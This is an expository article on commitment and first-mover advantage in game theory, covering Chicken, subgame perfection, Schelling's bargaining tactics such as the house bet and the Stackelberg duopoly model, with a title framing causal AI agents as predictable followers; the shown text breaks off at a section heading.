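# The value of moving first against a predictable best-responder: Schelling, Stackelberg and causal AI agents

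## Background: best responses, equilibrium and the order of moves

In game theory, a commitment is a voluntary, irreversible and visible restriction of one's own later choices. Such a restriction is usually a handicap in a decision that concerns nobody else, but it can be very valuable against an opponent who will see it and then choose whatever is best for themselves. The party that commits first is the leader, and the party that observes and then chooses is the follower. The American economist Thomas Schelling made commitment central to his account of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg had earlier worked out what a leading firm gains in a market with two firms. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because an AI that reasons in a certain way about the effects of its acts may respond to commitments in just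 the way that benefits a leader.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers, Anna and Ben, head towards each other on a single-lane road. Each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If both swerve, it is a draw, and if neither does, they crash. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the four outcomes, with Anna's first in each cell.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
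|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Anna goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

These numbers are payoffs, which measure how much a player wants each outcome, all things considered. If Anna cares about Ben's safety, her payoffs already include that. A strategy is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation in which the player might have to choose. When both drivers decide at once, each has only one choice to make, so a strategy is either "swerve" or "straight". When one driver can react to the other, that driver's strategy needs an instruction for each move the other might make.

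A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given the other player's strategy. If Ben is going to go straight, Anna's best response is to swerve, because a payoff of −1 is better than −10. If Ben is going to swerve, her best response is to go straight, because 1 is better than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Chicken has two equilibria that involve no randomness, one in which Anna goes straight and Ben swerves, and one in which they do the reverse. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either would do better by going straight.

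In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) gives the usual reason to expect players to end up at an equilibrium. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to do something else, so the prediction would be wrong. This argument is strong when a game has one equilibrium. In Chicken, it rules out two cells, but Anna and Ben disagree about which of the remaining two should happen.

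Chicken also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Ben goes straight with probability *q*. Anna's expected payoff is −*q* if she swerves and 1 − 11*q* if she goes straight, and the two are equal when *q* is one tenth. If both drivers go straight one time in ten, neither can do better by changing. They crash once in a hundred meetings, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1, which is worse than if both swerved. Myerson gives a starker example, closely related to Chicken, in which two people can each claim an asset or defer. If the asset is worth 99 and each loses 1 in a fight, then in the mixed equilibrium both claim 99% of the time and each has an expected payoff of zero. Myerson interprets ownership as one of the two equilibria without randomness, in which one party claims and the other defers.

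Suppose Anna pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben is watching. She can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table disappears. Ben now gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he drives straight, so he swerves and Anna gets 1. Removing one of Anna's options settles which of the two equilibria they reach, without changing Ben's payoffs or the way he chooses.

### What "moving first" means

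In the steering-wheel story, Anna acted before Ben, Ben saw what she did before he chose, and she could not take it back. She is a leader because of the last two facts together, not because she acted earlier.

In the standard theory, choosing earlier matters only if the other player learns of the choice before making their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but if neither learns the other's plan before choosing its own, game theorists treat the moves as simultaneous. If Anna had removed her steering wheel at home the night before and told nobody, Ben would face the original table with no new reason to swerve, and she would have given up her means of avoiding a crash for no gain.

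In experiments, the order of moves can affect play even when the second mover cannot see the first move. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) reviews experiments in which players knew who had moved first but not what that player had chosen. In games with several equilibria, the players tended to settle on the one the earlier mover preferred, as if the move had been visible. The paper's own experiment used two games with only one equilibrium each. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each name a sum between 4 and 8. Both receive the lower sum, plus a bonus for whoever named it and minus a penalty for the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly and the only equilibrium is the minimum claim. First movers claimed 5.57 on average against 6.14 for second movers, and 37% of them chose the equilibrium claim, against 15%. This shift was in the opposite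 direction from what visible moves would produce, because a first mover who really thought the other could see the claim should have named the maximum. In the other game, which involved investment and repayment, the order made no difference. Timing alone can therefore shift expectations slightly, but a leader could hardly rely on it.

Being observed is not enough either if the leader can still change course. A small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows this better than Chicken does. The row player's payoff is listed first.

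| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the row player one unit more than Down whatever the column player does. The column player can work out that she will play Up, so he plays Left, and each gets 1. If she could commit to Down and show him that she had, he would do better playing Right, and she would get 2. Merely announcing Down would not help, because if he played Right, she would switch to Up and get 3. He can foresee this, so he would still play Left.

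Anna's position is easier than that of Conitzer's leader. If Ben swerves, Anna wants to go straight anyway, and the missing steering wheel serves to convince him that she won't swerve first. Conitzer's leader would gladly undo her commitment, but it gets her an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

A leader cannot influence some followers by visibly committing to a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to confess. A suspect gets a payoff of 4 for confessing alone, 3 if both stay silent, 2 if both confess, and 0 for staying silent while the other confesses. Suppose the first suspect commits to silence and the second sees this. He compares 4 for confessing with 3 for silence, and confesses. If he had seen her confess, he would have compared 2 with 0 and confessed as well. His best response is the same in both cases, so neither action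 she could commit to would change his choice.

A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, which binds her to a set of probabilities. The follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn from them. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who visibly commits to rock will lose, but Conitzer notes that she is no worse off if she commits to playing each action with probability one third.

### Working back from the last move

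When players move in turn and see all earlier moves, we can predict the result by backward induction. We work out what the player making the last choice would do, take that as given, and do the same for the choice before it, continuing back to the first. In the version of Chicken where Anna goes first and Ben sees her irreversible choice, Ben's best plan is to swerve if she goes straight and go straight if she swerves. Anna anticipates this, so she expects 1 from going straight and −1 from swerving, and she goes straight.

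Nash equilibrium alone does not give this answer. Suppose Ben plans to go straight no matter what he sees. If Anna takes the plan as fixed, her best response is to swerve. Ben then gets 1 and has no reason to change his plan, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on Ben's threat to collide, which he would not carry out if Anna went straight. The definition allows this because Anna swerves, so Ben never has to act on the threat.

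The German economist Reinhard Selten closed the gap in 1965 with subgame perfection. A subgame starts at a single choice, made by a player who knows everything that has happened so far, and runs to the end of the game. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After Anna has gone straight, "go straight" is not a best response for Ben, so his plan cannot be part of a subgame perfect set of strategies.

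Business threats fail the same way. In an example from a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a monopolist earns 300 while a rival considers entering its market at a cost of 10. If the rival enters, the monopolist can share the market, which leaves the rival with 40 and itself with 50, or start a price war, which leaves the rival with −10 and itself with 0. The monopolist wants the rival to expect a price war, but once the rival has entered, sharing earns the monopolist more than fighting. The rival can see this in advance, so it enters and the monopolist shares. Because the monopolist cannot commit to fighting, it ends up with 50 instead of 300. If it could commit, the rival would stay out and there would be no price war.

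Myerson points out that when a threat or promise is valuable only for its influence on the other side's decision, there is usually no reason to carry it out once that decision has been made. Commitment changes the game, so subgame perfection still holds and no one has to act against their interests at the last moment. Rasmusen advises modellers to write "commit to fight" into the game as a separate move before the rival's decision, and then test for subgame perfection as usual. This forces the modeller to specify which acts a player can really bind itself to.

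The procedure assumes that every player expects the others to choose well at each later point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry discusses at length what happens when they doubt it. Such doubt lowers a leader's expected payoff. If Anna has no steering wheel and Ben fails to swerve with probability *e*, her expected payoff is 1 − 11*e*, which equals the payoff of a draw when *e* is one in eleven.

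### What there is to win, and the floor under the follower

Much of the writing on commitment concerns bargaining, which has its own vocabulary. A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still prefer a deal to no deal. The surplus is the parties' total gain from reaching a deal.

Rasmusen's account of nuisance lawsuits illustrates both. Suppose a weak claim has an expected award of 20. Filing costs the plaintiff 5, and a trial would cost the plaintiff a further 25 and the defendant 30. The plaintiff's threat to go to trial is not credible, because the trial would cost more than the expected award, so the defendant refuses to settle and the plaintiff never files. If the plaintiff instead pays the lawyer's 25 in advance, with no refund, going to trial is worth 20 more than giving up, and the threat becomes credible. The plaintiff would now settle for as little as 20,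 and the defendant would pay up to 50, the expected award plus the defence costs. Any settlement in between benefits both, with a surplus of 30 to divide. The prepayment does not determine how they divide it, but a plaintiff able to make one final offer could ask for the full 50 and keep 20 after filing and legal costs.

The last quantity is a floor. A follower's security level is the payoff it can be sure of whatever the leader does. To find it, take each of the follower's strategies, mixed ones included, note the worst that the leader could do against it, and pick the strategy whose worst case is best:

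security level = max over σ of [ min over *s* of *u*(*s*, σ) ]

Here σ is the follower's strategy, *s* is the leader's action and *u* is the follower's payoff. No leader can push a best-responder's payoff below this level, because the strategy that guarantees it remains available after any commitment, and a best response does at least as well.

In Chicken, Ben's security level is −1, which he can guarantee by swerving. He gets no more than that when Anna commits to going straight by removing her steering wheel. A follower can also do better than his security level. In Conitzer's game, the follower can guarantee himself only 0.5, by tossing a coin between Left and Right, but he gets 1 when the leader commits to Down. He would also get 1 without a leader, so the leader's extra unit doesn't reduce his payoff.

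### Causal decision theory

Taking the other side's strategy as fixed is a convention in game theory. Causal decision theory, a philosophical account of rational choice, gives a reason for it where the other side has already committed itself. The theory ranks acts by their expected utility, calculated as

EU(*A*) = Σ *P*(*A* > *O*) × *U*(*O*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*, *U* is the utility of an outcome, and *P*(*A* > *O*) is the probability that *O* would come about if the agent were to do *A*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested calculating with such "if" probabilities in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. Nothing a follower does now can cause a commitment it has already observed not to have been made. The theory therefore tells the follower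 to treat that commitment as fixed and choose the best response to it, which is the starting point for the argument that causal reasoners are easy to lead.

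## Schelling: why binding oneself gives bargaining power

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that the idea of commitment came to him in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, not the book itself. He then joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe, and spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, argues that aid negotiations did more to motivate Schelling's first essay on commitment than the national security and Cold War concerns that historians usually connect with the idea. The essay appeared in 1956 and became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

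### Why the price range settles nothing

Economists before Schelling usually concluded that the price was indeterminate when a single seller faced a single buyer. The mathematician John Nash published a general solution in 1950, but Fontaine notes that it assumed two highly rational bargainers and left out the negotiation before an agreement.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, concentrated on the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. He gives no figure for the seller, so suppose the seller would rather keep the house than sell it for less than $15,500. Both then prefer any price between these two figures to no sale, and the surplus is $4,500.

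Suppose a buyer and seller are about to settle on $18,000 for a house. The buyer would have paid up to $19,000, and the seller would have accepted as little as $17,000. Each knows this about the other, so each has a reason to hold out longer. The same problem arises at any other price in the range, because at least one of them would have conceded more. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. Each decides whether to concede based on whether they expect the other to.

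The concept of equilibrium does not determine the price either. If the buyer and seller both expect a price of $18,000 and each will refuse anything worse, neither can gain by holding out for a better price, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of every other price in the range. The house sale therefore resembles Chicken, but with thousands of equilibria instead of two.

Schelling therefore looked for the answer in the tactics that bargainers use, above all in "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He thought it was misleading to talk of bargaining strength, because intelligence, money and skill in debate can all be handicaps. A man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. If he looks calm and sensible, he also looks capable of changing his mind.

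### The house bet

The buyer would like to pay $16,000. She could announce that this is her limit, but the seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to her and has no reason to believe her. Schelling observes that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, since an auditor or a doctor can vouch for the truth, so he advises the buyer to make her claim true.

One way would be to make the house less valuable to her. If she likes it because it is close to her business, she could move the business. The house might then really be worth only $16,000 to her, but she would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

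A bet works better. The buyer signs an enforceable contract with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000 for the house, and she shows the contract to the seller. The table lists her gain or loss at several prices, compared with walking away.

| Price paid | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $16,001 | $3,999 | −$1,001 |
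| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |

At $16,001 she would pay $21,001 in all for a house worth $20,000 to her, so she would do better to walk away, as she would at any higher price. The seller can see this, so he sells for $16,000 and gains $500 rather than keep the house and gain nothing, and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

The size of the penalty matters. Let *v* be the value of the house to the buyer, *p* the price she demands and *F* the forfeit. If she pays some higher price *x*, her gain is *v* − *x* − *F*. For the bet to work, this must be negative for every *x* above *p*, including prices only a cent higher, which requires

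*F* ≥ *v* − *p*

Here, *v* − *p* is $4,000, so a forfeit of $4,000 would be enough. The extra $1,000 in Schelling's example gives the buyer a margin for error. Even if the seller believed the house was worth $21,000 to her, he would still expect her to refuse $16,001.

A smaller forfeit would help her less. With *F* at $3,000, she would still be willing to pay up to $17,000, since the house and the forfeit would then cost her exactly $20,000. Each extra dollar of forfeit lowers the most she would pay by a dollar, until that limit reaches the price she has demanded. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Schelling's Nobel prize, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), similarly remarks that commitments with a small penalty for reversal will not win large concessions. Later bargaining theorists focused mainly on partial commitments,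 which a bargainer can revoke at a cost. *Commitment Tactics* (1999), a chapter in a textbook on bargaining, treats Schelling's examples as commitments of this kind.

Schelling also points out a weakness in the bet. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the bet deters her from doing. The seller can therefore offer the third party a modest sum to release her, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party would get nothing from that sale, so he does better to accept. Once he releases her, the buyer and seller are back to bargaining over the original range.

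The bet is a weak commitment because the forfeit is only a transfer. If the buyer paid the $5,000, the third party would receive it, and the three of them together would be no poorer. If all three negotiated together, they would have the same surplus to divide as before. The bet therefore binds the buyer only to the extent that the seller finds it hard to bring the third party into the negotiation. The buyer could make this harder by choosing someone who is difficult to reach, or by betting with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much.

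In a footnote, Schelling gives a business example in which a supplier and its only customer can earn a joint profit of 100 by trading the right quantity. The supplier sells an outsider the right to a royalty of 100 on that quantity and, on any other quantity, a royalty greater than the joint profit. The outsider pays slightly less than 100 for this. The supplier now cannot afford any deal that gives it less than the whole joint profit, so the customer, seeing the contract, accepts the minimum. The supplier hands over its profit from the trade as the royalty but keeps the outsider's payment. Here too the customer could undo the arrangement by bargaining with the outsider. Schelling imagines firms that specialise in buying such royalties and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

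### A society in which promises bind

Schelling separates the logic of commitment from its practical difficulties by describing a culture in which everybody regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so an offer that includes them is final. If the two parties know each other's reservation prices, the first to make a firm offer wins.

In the house sale, a buyer who speaks first can push the price below $16,000. She can swear to pay no more than $15,501, and the seller still gains a dollar by accepting. If the seller speaks first, he can swear to take no less than $19,999, and she still gains a dollar. Who speaks first therefore changes the price by $4,498, even though the house and what each person wants stay the same.

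In a later chapter of his 1960 book, Schelling says that commitment turns an indeterminate bargain into a game with two moves, and that the power to commit is equivalent to having the first move. He adds that a bargainer who commits first, unlike the fastest runner in a foot race, has won nothing until the other party chooses to accept. She can influence that choice only by changing what the other party expects her to do.

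Now suppose that only some people belong to the cult that believes in the oath, and that everyone knows who they are. A buyer who belongs can say "$16,000, cross my heart", which makes her offer final by creating a new reservation price. If the seller does not belong and answers "$19,000", she knows that he is only bargaining and could still accept less. His money and his skill at argument don't remove her advantage, because he has no way to make himself unable to give in.

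When both parties can swear the oath, each wants to swear first. If they bargain by letter, both may have sworn to incompatible prices before either letter arrives. Each also needs to know the other's reservation price, and a party who doesn't know it will first try to discover it while concealing their own, as in ordinary haggling.

Schelling called it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, as the oath would allow. They have many methods, but most are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available. He concluded that, for most of the world, it is an empirical question who can commit, by what means, and how sure they can be that the other side will understand.

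### Devices for tying one's own hands

Much of Schelling's essay lists such methods. A simple one is to send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. If a company's board has authorised its agent to pay at most $16,000 for the house, and the directors cannot meet again for several months, the agent can truthfully say that a higher price is impossible. American negotiators gain similarly when Congress has fixed their position by law and will not reconvene before the talks end. If they were free to make the best deal they could, their foreign partners would expect them to concede eventually.

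An agent may also have different incentives from the person they represent. A driver trying to settle a claim out of court cannot threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company. The company will face many more claims, so it has more reason to protect its reputation for carrying out threats.

Reputation can bind a bargainer without any contract. If the buyer declares publicly enough that she will never pay more than $16,000, the loss of face from paying more may serve as the forfeit. This works only if people whose opinion matters to her learn both what she said and what she eventually paid, so an opponent with no such audience may try to keep the talks secret. If both sides have an audience and fear a deadlock, they may agree to keep the talks secret.

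Schelling's union example combines reputation with a loss of control. The officials want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade the members that the company can pay $2, and perhaps even that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. Management then faces officials who could not accept less even if they wanted to, because they would lose their jobs or the members would ignore them. The union has created the risk of a strike that its own leaders cannot prevent. Schelling calls this only a plausible purpose for the officials' behaviour, and says an observer can seldom tell a deliberate use of the tactic from an accidental one.

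Having other negotiations under way also helps. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with the others, while a company with one plant and one union cannot make this argument. Two parties who expect to negotiate with each other again can similarly say that giving way now would lead the other side to expect it next time. The other side can weaken such a commitment by making the result hard to compare with the original demand. If management replaces part of the wage with benefits that have no obvious cash value, observers cannot easily tell whether the union conceded, so the union has less reason to stand firm.

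Linking two issues in a negotiation can also change who pays. In one of Schelling's examples, A and B could carry out two projects. Each project costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. One party must do the whole project, and the other can't compensate them. If the projects are considered separately, A would never do either, so B does both and pays 6. But if B can link them and convincingly threaten to abandon both unless A does one, A must choose between getting nothing and paying 3 for benefits worth 4. A accepts, and B's cost falls to 3. B would rather do both projects alone than abandon them, so the threat works only if B can commit to it.

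Finally, a bargainer can attach a demand to a principle. It is hard to believe that anyone is unshakeably committed to a wage of $2.07½ when $2.02¼ is so close. A commitment to a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce $2.07½ is easier to believe. If the bargainer has successfully defended the principle before, a concession now would also damage it in future disputes. But principles need interpretation. Schelling notes that an opponent may be able to argue that "productivity" has several meanings, which would leave the bargainer's supporters unable to say whether she has kept her word. If she has already decided to concede a little, the opponent can help by showing her that a moderate concession is consistent with what she said before.

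Schelling draws five common features from the cases of the union, Congress and national leaders who stir up public opinion before international talks:

- Bargainers have to communicate the commitment persuasively as well as make it.
- Making it is difficult, and neither side can be quite sure how strong it is.
- The other side may be able to do something similar.
- The two sides rarely have equal access to the tactic. A democratic government's ability to tie itself to public opinion may differ from a totalitarian government's.
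- Bargainers may fix a position that the other side cannot meet, and the talks may then break down.

The last danger limits what a leader should ask for. If the buyer binds herself to pay no more than $15,000, the seller keeps the house and both lose their share of the surplus. Suppose she is certain that he would accept $18,000 but thinks there is a probability *r* that he would refuse $16,000. Committing to $18,000 gives her $2,000 for sure, and committing to $16,000 gives her an expected $4,000 × (1 − *r*), so the tougher commitment is better only if *r* is below one half. Either commitment also prevents her from starting at $16,000 and raising her offer if he refuses.

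When two parties bargain repeatedly, incompatible commitments need not do lasting damage. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two parties who can each commit, at a cost, to demanding a share of the surplus. If their commitments are incompatible, both get nothing in that period. Each agreement becomes the status quo for the next negotiation. The model has equilibria in which very patient parties lose almost none of the surplus as the cost of committing approaches zero. This shows only that such equilibria exist, and real parties may fail to reach one.

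### The last clear chance

Schelling named the logic these tactics share the "last clear chance", a term from accident law. Lawyers had come to use it for the principle behind an 1842 English ruling. A man had left his donkey fettered at the side of a road, where a wagon travelling too fast ran into it and killed it. The owner had been careless, but the court held the wagon's driver responsible because, by the time the wagon approached, only the driver could still prevent the collision.

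Two parties may both be able to prevent an accident but lose that ability at different times. A bargainer commits herself by deliberately giving up her ability first, where the other party can see it. He then has the last chance to avoid a loss that both would suffer, and he can take it only by choosing what she wants. Anna did this in Chicken when she threw away her steering wheel. Congress does it when it attaches an unwelcome provision to a bill at the end of a session, because the president must then accept the provision or lose the bill.

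A party can achieve the same effect by making itself helpless. Schelling cites a tactic that the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency", in which an agency deliberately spends its annual budget so early in the year that the government can hardly refuse it more. The agency is weak in the ordinary sense, since it has run out of money, but it gains bargaining power because the consequences of refusing are now obvious and the government has to decide whether to accept them.

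Schelling also suggests, half seriously, that the driver who wins a dispute over right of way may be the one who first becomes fully and visibly insured against everything. Unlike Anna, that driver can still swerve, but he no longer has a reason to avoid a collision, so the other must give way. The second driver can't respond by buying the same policy, because no company will insure him once the first driver has such cover.

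### What later theory kept, and what Schelling left open

Schelling taught through examples and did not offer a general mathematical theory. Myerson, who prefers general theories, argues that the book still had a decisive influence on such theories. Most game theorists in the 1950s studied how groups would divide the gains from cooperation. Selten remarked in 1964 that this approach assumed away Schelling's question of how people commit themselves to threats and promises. Selten and the Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi developed theories of games that include the timing of moves and what each player knows, and they later credited Schelling as the first to point out the strategic importance of firm commitments.

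Myerson also points out that the easiest explanation of how anyone can commit, an enforceable contract, already assumes a commitment. The house bet works because a court will enforce it, but judges and officials are people too, and something must induce them to punish those who break contracts and leave alone those who keep them.

Myerson takes his answer, reputation, from Schelling and shows how it can work without a court. In his example, two players meet for two rounds. The first round is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. The second round has two equilibria, one in which both are friendly and get 50 each, and one in which both are aggressive and get 20 each. The players expect to be friendly in the second round if both were friendly in the first,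 and aggressive otherwise.

A player who is aggressive in the first round gains 20 immediately, by getting 50 instead of 30, but loses 30 in the second round, by getting 20 instead of 50. As long as the players value a later payoff at more than two thirds of an immediate one, both are friendly from the start. The threat of aggression in the second round is credible because aggression is the best response to an opponent who is expected to be aggressive. If the second round were another Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat would not work, since both players would be aggressive in that round whatever had happened in the first.

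Reputation binds a player only to what other people think the player has promised. Myerson's example is the ancient Greek island of Melos, which Athens wanted to subdue. The Melians were Dorians, and they hoped to persuade Athens that its reputation was only for ruling islands settled by another Greek people, the Ionians. The Athenians believed that the other islands saw their claim as covering the whole Aegean and would revolt if Melos escaped, so they destroyed Melos at considerable loss to themselves. Either reading of the claim could have supported a stable reputation, and Athens was bound by the one its subjects held.

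Schelling says much less about the follower. In the "cross my heart" society, the party who receives a final offer can take it or leave it, and Schelling adds only that this party "chooses to take it". In the house sale, he allows one exception, a seller so angry that he keeps the house out of spite. This exception matters more as the buyer offers less. Refusing $16,000 would cost the seller $500, but refusing $15,501 would cost him only a dollar, so a very small taste for revenge would be enough to stop the sale. One could count that taste among the seller's payoffs and give him a higher reservation price, but the buyer would then need to know how much the seller resents being cornered.

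Fontaine also questions the assumption, in the house bet, that both parties want to negotiate and disagree only about the terms. This is reasonable between allies, who regard negotiation as normal. But an enemy may not want to negotiate at all, and then the leader cannot assume that the enemy will respond to a final offer by comparing its terms with having no deal.

Schelling also gives no general formula for what a commitment is worth. In the house sale, the bet's value depends on the price the buyer and seller would have agreed on without it. If they would have split the difference at $17,750, the bet raises the buyer's gain from $2,250 to $4,000. If she would have talked him down to $16,000 anyway, the bet is worth nothing. But Schelling started from the premise that nothing in the price range determines which price they would have agreed on. Measuring the gain from commitment therefore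 requires a case in which the outcome without it is already known.

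## Stackelberg's two firms: what the first mover gains

In 1838, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out how much two competing firms would produce if each chose its output without seeing the other's. With simple assumptions about demand and costs, his model has a single equilibrium, which determines what each firm earns without commitment. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, published in German in 1934 and in English only in 2011, von Stackelberg let one firm commit to its output first. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, call this perhaps the first model of commitment in game theory. Von Stackelberg wrote that economists had a settled theory of monopoly and of markets with many competitors, but still disagreed about the cases in between.

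### Both firms choose at once

Two firms make the same product at the same cost per unit. Each decides how much to make, and the price then falls until buyers take everything. The margin is the price minus the cost per unit. Suppose the margin is 12 minus the firms' total output. If firm 1 makes *q*₁ and firm 2 makes *q*₂, firm 1's profit is

*q*₁ × (12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

Take firm 2's output as fixed. Firm 1 earns nothing if it makes nothing, and also earns nothing if it makes 12 − *q*₂, because the margin is then zero. Between these points the profit curve is a symmetrical arch, so it peaks halfway:

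best response: *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂) / 2

Firm 2's best response has the same form. Both conditions hold only if each firm makes 4 units. The margin is then 4 per unit, and each firm earns 16.

Each firm would earn more, 18, if both made only 3. But if firm 2 makes 3, firm 1's best response is to make 4.5, which earns it 20.25. Firm 2 has the same incentive to make more, so making 3 each is not an equilibrium.

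### One firm commits first

Now suppose firm 1 can commit to an output *q*, and firm 2 sees it before choosing. The follower will make (12 − *q*) / 2. Total output is then *q* + (12 − *q*) / 2, which leaves a margin of (12 − *q*) / 2, so the leader's profit is

*q* × (12 − *q*) / 2

This is another arch, with zeros at 0 and 12 and a peak at 6. The table shows what happens at several outputs the leader might choose.

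| Leader's output | Follower's best response | Margin | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By making 6 units instead of 4, the leader raises its profit by 12.5% and cuts the follower's by about 44%. The firms' total profit falls from 32 to 27. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer's bet redistributed a fixed surplus, but here the leader gains 2 while the follower loses 7. Consumers benefit because they get 9 units instead of 8 and pay 1 less for each. The leader could push the follower down to its security level of zero by making 12, but it would then earn nothing itself.

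The leader gains only because the follower responds to its output. For each extra unit the leader makes, the follower makes half a unit less, so the price falls only half as far as it would if the follower's output were fixed. If the follower made 4 units regardless, a leader that made 6 would earn only 12 and would do best to make 4 as well.

We found this answer by backward induction, starting with the follower's choice. In a comment on the English translation of von Stackelberg's book, the economist Eric Maskin notes that the model anticipated subgame perfection by many years.

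The same percentages hold for markets of other sizes. Let *a* be the highest price any buyer would pay, minus the cost per unit. In the example, *a* is 12.

| | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, if they choose at once | *a* / 3 | *a*² / 9 |
| Leader | *a* / 2 | *a*² / 8 |
| Follower | *a* / 4 | *a*² / 16 |

The value of commitment is the leader's payoff with commitment divided by its payoff without, which here is 9/8 for every *a*. It is also 9/8 if the firms have different costs. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the two firms' values of *a*. The formulas in van Damme and Hurkens (1996), *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, give firm 1 a profit of

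- (2*a*₁ − *a*₂)² / 9 if the firms choose at once
- (2*a*₁ − *a*₂)² / 8 if firm 1 leads
- (3*a*₁ − 2*a*₂)² / 16 if firm 1 follows

These results hold as long as the follower still finds it worth producing. Costs affect the follower's loss much more than the leader's percentage gain. If *a*₁ is 11 and *a*₂ is 12, firm 1 would lose about 54% of its profit by following, and firm 2 about 35%.

### Why the leader must be unable to cut back

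Once the follower has chosen 3, the leader would earn more by producing 4.5 than 6 (20.25 instead of 18). If it could still cut its output, it would, and the follower can foresee this. If the follower expects 4.5, its best response is 3.75. The leader's best response to that is 4.125, and so on until both firms are back at 4. As in Conitzer's small game, the leader would like to undo its commitment, and it benefits from committing only because it can't.

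The same thing happens if the leader commits to an output that the follower can't see. The follower has to guess the output, and 4 is the only guess consistent with both firms' best responses. A follower that can see the output might threaten to flood the market unless the leader produces less, but it would lose money by carrying out the threat.

### How a factory can bind a firm

A firm can make cutting output unattractive by paying part of its costs in advance. Suppose *r* of each unit's cost pays for the plant and the rest pays for labour and materials. The leader builds its plant first and can't resell it, and the follower can see the plant. Both firms then choose their outputs at the same time.

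Making one unit less now saves the leader only the labour and materials. As long as it has unused plant, its best response to a follower's output of *q* is therefore (12 + *r* − *q*) / 2 instead of (12 − *q*) / 2. If *r* is 3 and the follower makes 3 units, the leader's best response is 6. Once it has built a plant for 6 units, the leader therefore no longer gains by cutting its output to 4.5.

With a smaller *r*, the plant binds the leader less tightly. Solving the two best responses together shows that the most the leader can make the follower expect is

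4 + 2*r* / 3

If *r* is 1.5, this is 5. A leader that built a plant for 6 units would produce only 5. It would earn 17.5 on its sales and waste 1.5 on the idle capacity, leaving it with 16, the same as it would earn without leading. As with the forfeit in the house bet, a larger cost makes a stronger commitment possible.

In the economist Michael Spence's 1977 model, an established firm keeps rivals out by holding spare capacity, which they expect it to use in full if they enter. Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that the firm would use it all only if that were profitable once a rival had entered. In Dixit's model, capacity deters rivals by changing how much the firm would choose to produce after entry, so capacity it would leave idle has no effect.

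Keeping a rival out can raise the leader's profit by far more than 12.5%. Suppose the follower must pay 7 to enter the market. If the leader makes about 6.7 units, the follower can earn only 7 before paying this cost, so a slightly larger output keeps it out. Alone in the market, the leader earns about 35.5, almost twice what it earns by making 6 and sharing the market. But the follower must believe that the leader would still make 6.7 if the follower entered, which requires *r* to be at least about 4.1. The monopolist in Rasmusen's example, who could not credibly threaten a price war, lacked an investment of this kind.

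Large plants also take a long time to build. Dewit and Leahy (2006) cite a finding that titanium dioxide producers typically took at least four years from deciding to build a plant to starting it up. They point out that a firm facing such delays may be able to commit to the timing of its investment before it can credibly commit to the amount.

### When it is better to follow

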